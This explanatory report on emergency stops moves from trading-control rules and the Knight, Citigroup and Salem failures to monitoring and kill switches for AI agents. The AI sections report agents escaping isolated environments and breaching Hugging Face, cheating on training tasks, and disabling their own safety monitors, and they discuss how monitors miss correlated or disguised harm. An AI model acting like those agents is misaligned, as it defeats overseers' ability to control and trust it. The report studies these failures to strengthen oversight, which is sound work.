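Knight broke a rule that was already in force, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010. It requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed its pre-set credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. These controls are called *pre-trade limits* because they work before an order reaches the market. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

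Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the rule. The department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, another Knight system mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed only that system. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the router case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the rule.

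European law also requires a kill switch, which it calls "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which lets it cancel one program's orders without cancelling the others.

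The kill functionality can cancel unexecuted orders, which are still waiting at an exchange, but it cannot reverse a completed trade. Cancelling orders also does not stop a faulty algorithm from sending new ones, so the firm must shut down the algorithm too. Article 14 requires the firm to be able to do this without creating disorderly trading, and to review and test its continuity arrangements, including those for a shutdown, every year.

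Article 15 adds pre-trade limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages. It also requires a throttle that counts how often a strategy has repeated itself. After a set number of repetitions, the throttle switches off the trading system, which stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With a sensible limit, this latch would probably have stopped Power Peg within seconds.

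The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the regulation allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures for its different systems instead of a single button. However, one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any part of them, immediately.

Trading venues have their own kill switch. Under the FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a venue can cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them, for example because its computers have frozen. The venue can also cancel them if its order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the operator or the regulator has suspended trading.

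### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. A unit cost more than $7,600, so the form created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the two British regulators that investigated, each describe the case in a *Final Notice* (2024). Together they fined the firm almost £62 million.

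The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the program multiplied 58 million by a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the right amount. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without reading the rest, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that gave the total as about $196 billion. The FCA traced what happened to the basket:

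| Stage | Orders left | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| As the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| After the blocks that a trader could not override | 291 | $196 billion |
| After the trading system rejected orders with missing data or closed markets | 284 | $189 billion |
| After automatic suspensions during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. It could have sold much more, but the trading algorithm had split the orders into small pieces to sell over the whole day. Splitting orders is an ordinary way to get a better price, and here it also gave the trader time to notice the mistake. Even so, an index of European shares fell by about 4% within five minutes of the sale starting, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

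The monitoring staff did not catch the error. The trader discovered it independently at 9.07, on a risk screen that showed a large short position instead of the expected long one, and cancelled the basket by 9.10 after several attempts. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, that desk was phoning colleagues and reading the newswires to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email about 20 minutes after the cancellation.

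### Hard blocks and warnings

A *hard block* cancels an order that exceeds a limit, and the trader can't override it. A *soft block* displays a warning that the trader can dismiss. Citigroup's form showed messages about both kinds in a single list. According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 messages concerned hard blocks. The soft blocks stopped no orders, but the hard blocks stopped $248 billion of them even though the trader had not read the list.

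However, the hard blocks limited each stock to $2 billion and 200 million shares but did not limit the basket as a whole. On the value limit alone, 349 orders of just under $2 billion each, almost $700 billion in total, could have passed. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The same block in London would have cancelled the entire order, but London had only a soft block at $100 million. Its warning, at the bottom of the list, was that the program could not calculate the basket's value because market data was missing. The missing value should itself have stopped the order, for the same reason that a dead man's switch stops a system when its signal disappears.

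People can also weaken a hard block by changing its limit. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of Citigroup changed the maximum order value in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes were increases. On the desk with the mistaken basket, a control suspended trading in any stock whose price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order was placed. Staff raised that limit from 5% to 15% when the pandemic began in March 2020, and nobody reviewed the new figure until after the error. Choosing such a threshold is a statistical problem, as it is for anomaly scores.

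An earlier incident at Citigroup began in January 2021, when staff asked for the removal of a check that another system already carried out. A software bug switched off several other checks too, including one for duplicate orders. That May, the order router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and it had generated more than a million by the time a support team cancelled them. The exchange noticed the abnormal orders, but Citigroup's monitoring staff did not, because their alarm came from one of the checks that had been switched off.

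### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, European regulators responded to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets by reviewing how investment firms use pre-trade controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but practices often differed and were not always robust.

The briefing is not binding, but its advice would close several of the gaps at Citigroup. ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders should not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Any change to a hard limit should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. To dismiss a soft block, a trader should have to take a deliberate step, such as retyping the order, and a cluster of soft warnings should alert the staff who monitor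 trading. ESMA also recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after they change its thresholds, alerts or kill-switch logic.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, and many applied these on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Testing was less consistent. Some firms used unsophisticated simulations or too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that bought algorithms from outside relied on the vendor's tests. Some had not documented who was responsible for the controls, and in some cases compliance staff barely understood how the controls worked. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) records that the regulator asked two of the firms to formally attest that they would make the necessary progress.

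These findings are fairly reassuring about pre-trade limits, but the published review gives no results for kill functionality. A firm may go years without using its emergency stop, whereas a pre-trade limit is tested to some extent whenever an order breaches it. Citigroup's internal auditors had warned in 2018 that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave the firm unable to monitor properly when a kill switch was activated and when business resumed.

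### Halting the whole market

Kill functionality stops one firm's orders, while a *market-wide circuit breaker* stops everyone's trading when a share index falls by a set percentage in a day. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. China introduced a tighter rule in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5% and a halt for the rest of the day at 7%. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

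One possible reason is the *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell as the index nears a known threshold. Suppose the Chinese index is down 4% and an investor plans to sell some shares tomorrow. If the index falls another percentage point, she may be unable to sell when she needs to, so she sells now. Other investors reason the same way, and their sales push the index to the threshold they feared.

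*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models a market with two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares, a risk they can tolerate while they can sell quickly if prices drop. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to reduce their borrowing before it begins. The price at the halt threshold then depends on what the pessimists are willing to pay. Investors anticipate this, so a circuit breaker can lower prices and make them more volatile well before any halt, which makes a halt more likely.

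China's experience fits the model, but it is weak evidence because Chinese shares might have fallen as far without the rule. The American record partly conflicts with the model. In March 2020 the S&P 500 set off the 7% pause on four days but did not reach 13% on any of them. The distance between thresholds may matter, because after the first pause Chinese investors were only two percentage points from losing the rest of the day's trading, while American investors were six points from another 15-minute pause. The American record doesn't rule out a magnet effect on the way down to 7%.

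The effect depends on many people knowing the threshold and expecting to lose money if they are locked in. A single AI agent processing a company's invoices doesn't involve such a group. Something similar could happen if an AI provider announced that it would cut off all customers once their total load passed a certain level, because each customer would have a reason to submit work early.

### From trading to AI agents

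Citigroup had limits on single stocks but none on the whole basket, and an AI agent's controls could easily have the same gap. Suppose the wholesale company blocks any payment above $5,000. An agent following a forged invoice could still make 200 payments of $4,900 and lose $980,000. If the company also capped total payments at $50,000 an hour, the eleventh payment in an hour would fail. Both limits belong at the last point before payments reach the bank. Knight had no adequate check at the equivalent point, just before its orders reached the market. If a limit trips, the engineers should cut the agent off before they start repairing it.

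Payments suit this treatment because they resemble trades, where every order has to go through an exchange that can refuse or cancel it. But an AI agent with a browser and an email account can affect the world by many routes, and often nobody on the receiving end is responsible for refusing its actions. Khan's gate for AI agents can't block an action that bypasses it.

Trades are also easy to measure. Each has a price and a size, so a program can add up thousands of them and compare the total with a limit. An agent that emails a customer list to a stranger sends one message of ordinary length, and no obvious number sets it apart from other messages. A firm can usually undo an unwanted trade by trading the other way, even if it loses a lot of money, as Knight did. The wholesale company has no similar way to undo the email once its customer list has been sent.

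Some trading algorithms now use AI. ESMA notes that neither the EU's main law on financial markets nor its detailed regulation on algorithmic trading specifically addresses AI, but firms can cover it in the annual assessments they already do. It says retraining a machine-learning component is a reason to consider new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent, a condition that would also suit a company that rents its AI model.

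## Anomaly scores as triggers: how OpenAI's agent alarms lead to a pause

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses automated monitors to check whether its AI agents are doing something dangerous, because it can't rely on a simple limit on price or size, as a broker can with share orders. It expanded this monitoring after July 2026, when agents it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

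OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the new procedure. As the model produces each piece of text, small detectors check its internal activity for worrying patterns. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, tool use and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something of concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

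Under this rule, doubt is enough for a pause, so staff don't have to prove that anything is wrong. But even if everyone meets the two half-hour targets, an agent could keep working for an hour after the monitor first detects a problem, which is longer than Knight Capital's faulty router ran. The monitoring also adds to the computing power used by the models it covers, by roughly 20% according to OpenAI's estimate.

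Eight days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the company was working towards graded responses and ultimately aimed to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. It also claimed that OpenAI's current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim in retrospect, since it had not switched on these monitors for the tests in question.

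OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. The replay was probably also an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve the monitor's detection of these particular kinds of behaviour.

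### An alarm in September and a new switch in November

In September a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. This incident is better evidence that the monitor works than the replay is, because nobody had tuned the monitor to it, although the timings again come from OpenAI.

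In November OpenAI announced a central stop for its research computers, which it describes in *Control Room*. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job has an identity number. When a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue, and after a stop order it refuses the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software reuses recent permissions for a short time instead of checking again for every request. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the software refuses all requests, like a dead man's switch.

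CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. A script the model had already written could therefore still do damage.

*OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, in The Indian Express, reports that the monitoring system can now order a stop itself, depending on the details and severity of the problem. That brings OpenAI closer to the automatic shutdown it described in August. But CIOL notes that the company has not said how often it has used Control Room to end jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI has set its thresholds sensibly.

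### From behaviour to a score

OpenAI's monitors are themselves partly AI models, but a basic anomaly score needs only an average and a measure of how much the behaviour usually varies. Take an invented agent that makes an average of 20 tool calls a minute, with a standard deviation of 5. (The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.) The score is the distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation:

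```
score = (calls this minute - 20) / 5
```

A minute with 45 calls scores 5, and a minute with 15 calls scores −1. The scale has no upper limit, unlike the accounts agent's scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

If the number of calls per minute follows a bell curve, a normal minute will score above 3 about once in 740 minutes, so an agent that works around the clock will exceed a limit of 3 about twice a day by chance. A limit of 5 would produce a false alarm once every six or seven years. Real agents tend to work in bursts, so they would cause false alarms more often than this.

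A high anomaly score doesn't necessarily mean harm, and a harmful act may barely raise the score. Leaking a customer list, for example, adds only one tool call to the usual number in a minute. The operator therefore has to choose measurements related to the harm. For the accounts agent, counting payments to new bank accounts would work better than counting every tool call.

### Slow drift

Suppose the agent gradually speeds up to 25 calls a minute and stays there. Each minute scores only 1, which is too ordinary to justify an alarm, but a long series of such minutes is suspicious. A running total can catch it:

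```
each minute:
    total = total + score - 0.5
    if total is below 0: total = 0
    if total is 5 or more: raise an alarm
```

At 25 calls a minute, the total grows by 0.5 each minute (the score of 1 minus the allowance of 0.5) and reaches the limit of 5 after ten minutes. When the agent behaves normally, its score averages zero, so subtracting the allowance each minute tends to bring the total back down.

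With random variation around the new rate of 25, a limit of 3 on single minutes would take about 44 minutes on average to catch the same change. The running total is about four times as fast and also produces fewer false alarms. Assuming a bell curve, it gives one roughly every 16 hours, compared with one every 12 hours for the single-minute limit. The single-minute limit is still better for a sudden burst, which it catches at once, so an operator might reasonably use both.

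The allowance also determines how much drift the operator will tolerate. At 22 calls a minute the score is 0.4, less than the allowance, so the total will stay low for a long time. Drift is a more serious problem if the monitoring program recalculates "normal" every week from the agent's recent behaviour. An agent that adds one call a minute each week will then never look unusual, even after it has doubled its activity. The operator can prevent this by comparing the agent with a fixed period of good behaviour and requiring a person to approve any new baseline.

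Drift can also occur during training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July breach, it found that the rate of complex cheating on tasks had risen as training went on. OpenAI might have noticed the problem earlier if it had been measuring that rate at the time and keeping a running total.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. In another invented case, a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions, 10 of them harmful. Its detector flags 95% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second, independent check then examines every flagged session, correctly confirming 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless ones.

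| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Chance that a session is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 9.5 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | About 8.6 | About 10 | 46% |

After the first check, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If staff spent half an hour on each, they would need about 500 hours. They would probably start to dismiss alarms without looking closely, as Citigroup's trader did with 711 warnings. After the second check, about 19 alarms remain and nearly half are real, so a 30-minute review of each becomes practical. However, adding the second check raises the number of harmful sessions the company misses from 0.5 to about 1.4 out of 10.

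The calculation depends on the two checks making their mistakes for different reasons. An authorised security exercise looks like an attack, and it could easily fool both. If half of the first check's false alarms also fooled the second, 500 would remain instead of 10. (Letting several monitors vote runs into the same difficulty.)

OpenAI arranges its monitors in a similar sequence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company designed the first layer to catch as much as possible, even if that causes some false alarms. An AI reviewer then looks at the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the events in more detail. Training runs of the most advanced models go straight to the reviewer.

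These layers are probably not fully independent, because they all examine the same agent's activity and a misleading record could cause errors in more than one of them. Diario TI also reports that sensitive work goes through a further stage, which compares the agent's transcript with network records that should be harder for the agent to falsify.

OpenAI also sends for further review a random 5% of the activity that the first layer did not flag, which can reveal what that layer misses. If reviewers found two harmful sessions in the sample, the company could estimate that the first layer had missed about 40 in total. But the method works poorly for very rare harms. In the example above, the first layer misses one harmful session in every two million, and a 5% sample of those two million would usually not include it.

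### When a stop is worth its cost

The probability of harm at which the company should stop a session depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the session is harmful, C the loss from a needless stop, and L the loss from failing to stop a harmful session.

If the company stops the session, it makes a mistake only when the session is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it lets the session continue, the expected cost is p × L. Stopping is cheaper when:

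```
p × L > (1 - p) × C
p × L + p × C > C
p > C / (C + L)
```

Suppose a needless stop costs $2,000 and a missed harmful session costs $98,000. The company should then stop any session with more than a 2% chance of being harmful. That chance is only 0.9% after an alarm from the first check alone but 46% after alarms from both, so the company should wait for both before stopping the session. If a missed harmful session cost $2 million instead, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, and the company should stop the session after the first alarm, even though that alarm is almost certainly false.

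The p in this formula is a probability of harm, so an operator can't simply use an anomaly score as p. A score of 0.93 might correspond to a 1% chance of harm or a 60% chance, depending on how rare harmful sessions are. Someone has to work out the relation from past cases, which don't exist for harms that have never happened. Both p and L are then guesses, but the formula is still useful because it shows how much the answer changes when the guesses change.

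It also explains why operators use graded responses. Suppose slowing a session down costs the company only $100 if the session was harmless and prevents half the loss if it was harmful. With the figures above, the company should let a session run if the chance of harm is below about 0.2%, slow it down between 0.2% and 3.7%, and stop it above 3.7%. Without the option to slow sessions down, it should stop them above 2%. A session flagged only by the first check would run slowly while the second check examined it.

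### When nobody answers

An alarm at three in the morning may go unanswered, so the operator has to decide in advance whether the system should pause or keep running until somebody responds.

Suppose a harmful session does $10,000 of damage an hour, a needless pause costs $200 an hour, and nobody looks at the alarm for eight hours. If both checks have flagged the session, the expected cost is about $37,000 for continuing and less than $900 for pausing. If only the first check has flagged it, the expected cost is about $750 for continuing and $1,600 for pausing. It is therefore cheaper to pause by default after strong alarms and continue after weak ones. OpenAI likewise reserves its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts.

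On 27 June 2026, more than a week before the breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The evaluation would continue unless the staff found a reason to stop it. Under the August rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false to keep it running, which is harder.

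OpenAI's rule still lets the activity continue during the 30 minutes. A monitor that OpenAI describes for long-running sessions can instead pause the session as soon as it detects a possible problem, and the user can resume the work if the alarm was false. Pausing first seems better whenever a pause is safe and causes little disruption, which may not be true for a car in traffic. It also removes much of the pressure that a deadline puts on tired staff to call an alarm false so that work can continue.

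### SafetyDrift: predicting a violation

An agent might read customer records, write a summary and email it to an outside address. Each step looks normal by itself, but together they may leak private data. Perez cites a monitor for sequences like this, which Dhodapkar and Pishori designed in *SafetyDrift* (2026).

After each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two measures never fall, because later steps don't erase earlier access. Twelve fixed rules convert the combination into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, reading a password counts as elevated, and then using the network in a way that can't be undone counts as violated. An agent that reaches the last level stays there, because actions such as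 sending an email can't be reversed.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on the model Claude Sonnet through 40 tasks in a simulated environment. They collected 357 runs and used 285 of them to estimate how often an agent moves from each level to another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current level. From the mild level, agents had a 13% chance of a violation on the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated. From elevated, the chance of a violation on the next step was 7%. The chance that an agent at the mild level commits a violation within two steps is therefore:

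```
0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) = about 0.24
```

The same calculation over five steps gives about 46% on average, but the chance varies widely by type of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code debugging, the chance was below 5% whatever level the agent started at. The monitor therefore uses separate figures for each type of task and intervenes when the probability passes a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat this threshold as a policy decision and suggest a lower one for a medical agent than for a coding assistant, which is consistent with the cost rule.

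They compared the monitor with three others on the remaining 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation:

| Monitor | Violations caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| AI judge that sees one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| AI judge that also sees the last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

Each of these monitors missed some misbehaviour in the staged tasks. An agent may take a step every few seconds, so SafetyDrift's average warning of 3.7 steps is more useful for triggering an automatic rule than for alerting a person who has to read the transcript first.

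SafetyDrift's results may mainly show that some types of task were much riskier than others. Of the 357 runs, 186 contained a violation, and 180 of those were data handling or communication tasks. A rule that flagged every task of those two types and no others would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless runs. That is about as good as SafetyDrift, without any prediction. The experiment also provides little evidence that the monitor can tell a dangerous communication task from a safe one, because all 100 communication runs ended in a violation.

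Some of those violations may not have been real. The monitor records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but doesn't check the email's contents, so an agent that removed the private details would still count as having leaked them. The monitor's rules also labelled most of the steps in the data, so SafetyDrift was largely predicting violations as its own rules define them, while the AI judges had to use their own definitions. Nearly all the runs used a single model, in simulated environments.

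More than half of the test runs contained a violation, a much higher share than ordinary office work should produce. If SafetyDrift kept its false-alarm rate of 11.8% on the million sessions in the earlier example, it would flag about 118,000 harmless ones. The test had so few runs that the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 27%. A company could use such a monitor to choose which sessions to review, but it shouldn't let the monitor stop a session without a further check.

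### Whether detection is the hard part

By OpenAI's own figures, Control Room takes at most 35 seconds to carry out a stop order, while the alert and review before it may take an hour. This gives some support to an objection to the whole discussion of kill switches, which is that stopping an AI system is easy once somebody knows it needs stopping.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, and Fortune (2026) notes that this text does not always reflect the model's real aims. Pachocki said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this text. A lack of alerts doesn't prove that an agent is safe either, since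 OpenAI agents disabled or weakened their own monitoring during two coding jobs in October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

But OpenAI had warnings before the July breach. An internal team noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, and the alert came on 27 June. The people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. A more sensitive monitor would have produced more warnings, and the company might have misjudged those too. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run. These rules address the weakness more directly than a better detector would.

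Perez separates the question of what evidence justifies a stop from the questions of who may order one and what can technically be halted. He had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible, either the legal authority to order it or the technical means to carry it out was missing. For AI agents it was mostly the technical means, so an earlier alarm would often have reached an operator who had no working way to halt the agent.

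## Voting before a shutdown: reactor trips and the Triton attack

If a system has only one monitor, it keeps running through any hazard the monitor misses and shuts down at every false alarm. Nuclear plants reduce both risks with m-of-n voting, in which n sensors monitor the same hazard and the reactor shuts down when at least m of them signal it.

### How a reactor trips

A reactor trip is a rapid shutdown in which control rods drop into the core and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American reactors, and the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* explains how a common design trips automatically. If the pressure of the cooling water gets too high, this happens:

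1. Four sensors measure the pressure. Each belongs to its own channel, with separate wiring and a separate power supply.
2. In each channel, a comparator checks the reading against a limit of 2,385 pounds per square inch. At the limit, it switches its output off.
3. All four outputs go to two independent logic circuits, called trains. When any two outputs are off, each train cuts the current to a coil that holds its own circuit breaker closed.
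4. The breakers open and cut the power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, so the rods fall.

The two breakers are in series, so opening either one drops the rods. The channels therefore vote two-of-four and the breakers one-of-two.

Each step works by removing power. A dead power supply in one channel counts as a vote for shutdown, and if the whole protection system loses power, the reactor trips, so the relays act as a dead man's switch. This design suits control rods because gravity moves them, but emergency cooling pumps need electricity to run, so the protection system has to switch them on.

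The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* gives two reasons for having several sensors. Staff can test them while the reactor is running, and one faulty sensor doesn't shut the reactor down. During a test, a technician can put one of the four channels into its tripped state. A signal from any one of the other three is then enough to trip the reactor.

### How the voting rule changes the errors

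Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real hazard and a 1% chance of signalling when there is none. If the channels fail independently, a two-of-three vote misses a hazard when at least two channels miss it:

```
exactly two miss:   3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000297
all three miss:     0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01     = 0.000001
total:              0.000298, or about 0.03%
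```

The same method gives the other figures:

| Rule | Chance of missing a hazard | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| One-of-two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two-of-two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two-of-three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two-of-four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

With two channels, the operator has to choose which error to reduce. One-of-two voting makes sense if a needless stop has minor consequences, and two-of-two if a needless stop is dangerous and a missed hazard is not. A third channel can reduce both errors at once. A fourth makes misses much rarer still but false stops slightly more common. It also leaves three working channels during a test, although the chance of a false stop rises to almost 3% while one channel is in its tripped state.

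### Salem: two breakers that stuck together

Twice in four days in February 1983, both breakers failed to open at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Dircks (1983) detailed the failures for the NRC's commissioners in *Salem Restart Status Report*.

On 25 February the protection system correctly signalled a trip of Unit 1, but neither breaker opened. The operators took 20 to 30 seconds to assess the plant and then tripped the reactor by hand. They realised only about half an hour later that the automatic system had failed.

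The same failure had gone unnoticed on 22 February. An electrical fault had set off many alarms, and a supervisor ordered a manual trip at almost the same moment as the automatic signal arrived. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off its switch and had to put it back before using it. Plant staff discovered that the automatic trip had failed only on 26 February, when NRC questions led them to look more closely at a computer printout.

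The vote had worked on both days, but a latch had jammed on the breakers. Each breaker's latch should release when its coil loses power, which was supposed to make it safe in a power failure. The automatic signal used only this latch. The manual switch also operated a second device on each breaker, which opens the breaker when it receives power, and that device evidently worked.

This was a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards. NRC staff found no single main reason why the latches stuck but listed dirt, wear and a lack of lubrication. The plant had no maintenance procedure for these breakers and had done no preventive maintenance since installing them. It tested them by operating them every week, which may have added to the wear.

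One breaker on Unit 2 had already failed to open on 6 January. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the latches on all of Unit 1's trip breakers. Dircks lists corrosion from improper lubrication that January as another possible cause, so this maintenance may have caused the same fault in both breakers. Both had opened correctly on 20 February, so one successful test is weak evidence that a breaker will open the next time.

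The operators on 25 February had a warning panel that showed the automatic trip order, but they neither understood nor trusted the panel. Their distrust was partly justified, because later tests found that a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could light the panel without tripping the reactor. The NRC told the plant that operators should trip the reactor by hand as soon as they had a clear sign of a trip order, without first assessing the whole plant. It considered an alarm on this panel alone a good enough reason, although that would occasionally cause an unnecessary shutdown.

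The NRC's *Issue 75* lists changes the regulator then required at other plants. At plants with similar reactors, the automatic signal had to operate the breakers' second opening device as well as the latch. Staff also had to test each device independently.

According to NRC records of a meeting about the lessons of Salem, W. Kerr asked how adding a different kind of shutdown system would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. The objection is reasonable, since people who neglect one device may neglect another. But different mechanisms are less likely to jam at the same time, and at Salem the second device allowed the operators to stop the reactor.

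### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

The figures for the voting rules apply to channels that fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects every channel at once. Each channel still misses 1% of hazards, but it misses 0.1% of hazards because of the shared cause and 0.9% because of its own faults.

| Rule | Missed through separate faults | Missed through the shared cause | Total missed |
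|---|---|---|---|
| One-of-two | 0.008% | 0.1% | 0.108% |
| Two-of-three | 0.024% | 0.1% | 0.124% |
| Two-of-four | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 0.100% |

The two-of-four rule now misses about 250 times as many hazards as before, nearly all of them because of the shared cause. Even a hundred channels could not bring the total miss rate below 0.1%, but halving the probability of the shared cause would almost halve that rate.

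The operator would therefore do better to spend money on making the existing sensors less alike than on adding a fifth. It can buy them from different makers or have different crews maintain them. Reactor designers also measure several physical quantities, so an accident usually sets off more than one kind of trip. If every pressure sensor has the same defect, a temperature sensor may still detect the accident.

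### AI monitors built on the same model

A company that lets several AI monitors vote on stopping an agent can easily repeat Salem's mistake. Suppose it has three copies of one model read the agent's transcript, and stops the agent when two of them flag a problem. The copies have the same weights and training, so a forged invoice that gets past one will probably get past all three.

If each of the three copies misses 1% of harmful sessions and all three share half of those misses, the vote misses about 0.51%. The company then pays three times as much for monitoring and misses about half as many harmful sessions. If the copies always gave the same answer, voting would work no better than using one copy.

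Models from different developers should do better, but perhaps by less than the company hopes, because they learn from much of the same text. They may also all read the same misleading transcript, as OpenAI's layers of monitors might. A monitor that uses different evidence probably helps more than another that reads the same transcript. For the accounts agent, one monitor could read the transcript and a second could count payments to new bank accounts. A third, which the agent cannot access, could compare each payee with a list of known suppliers.

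The company can stage incidents to estimate how often its monitors miss the same ones. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of 100 staged incidents. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to miss the same incident only once. If they share eight misses, the second monitor adds very little, because it catches only two of the incidents the first one missed, even though it catches 90 of the 100 overall.

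### Triton: an attack on the safety system

An attacker can also create a shared fault. In 2017 intruders reached a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which are programmable computers that shut down an industrial process if it becomes dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that the intruders used malicious software called Triton in June and again in August. Triton's design gave them complete remote control of the safety system. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

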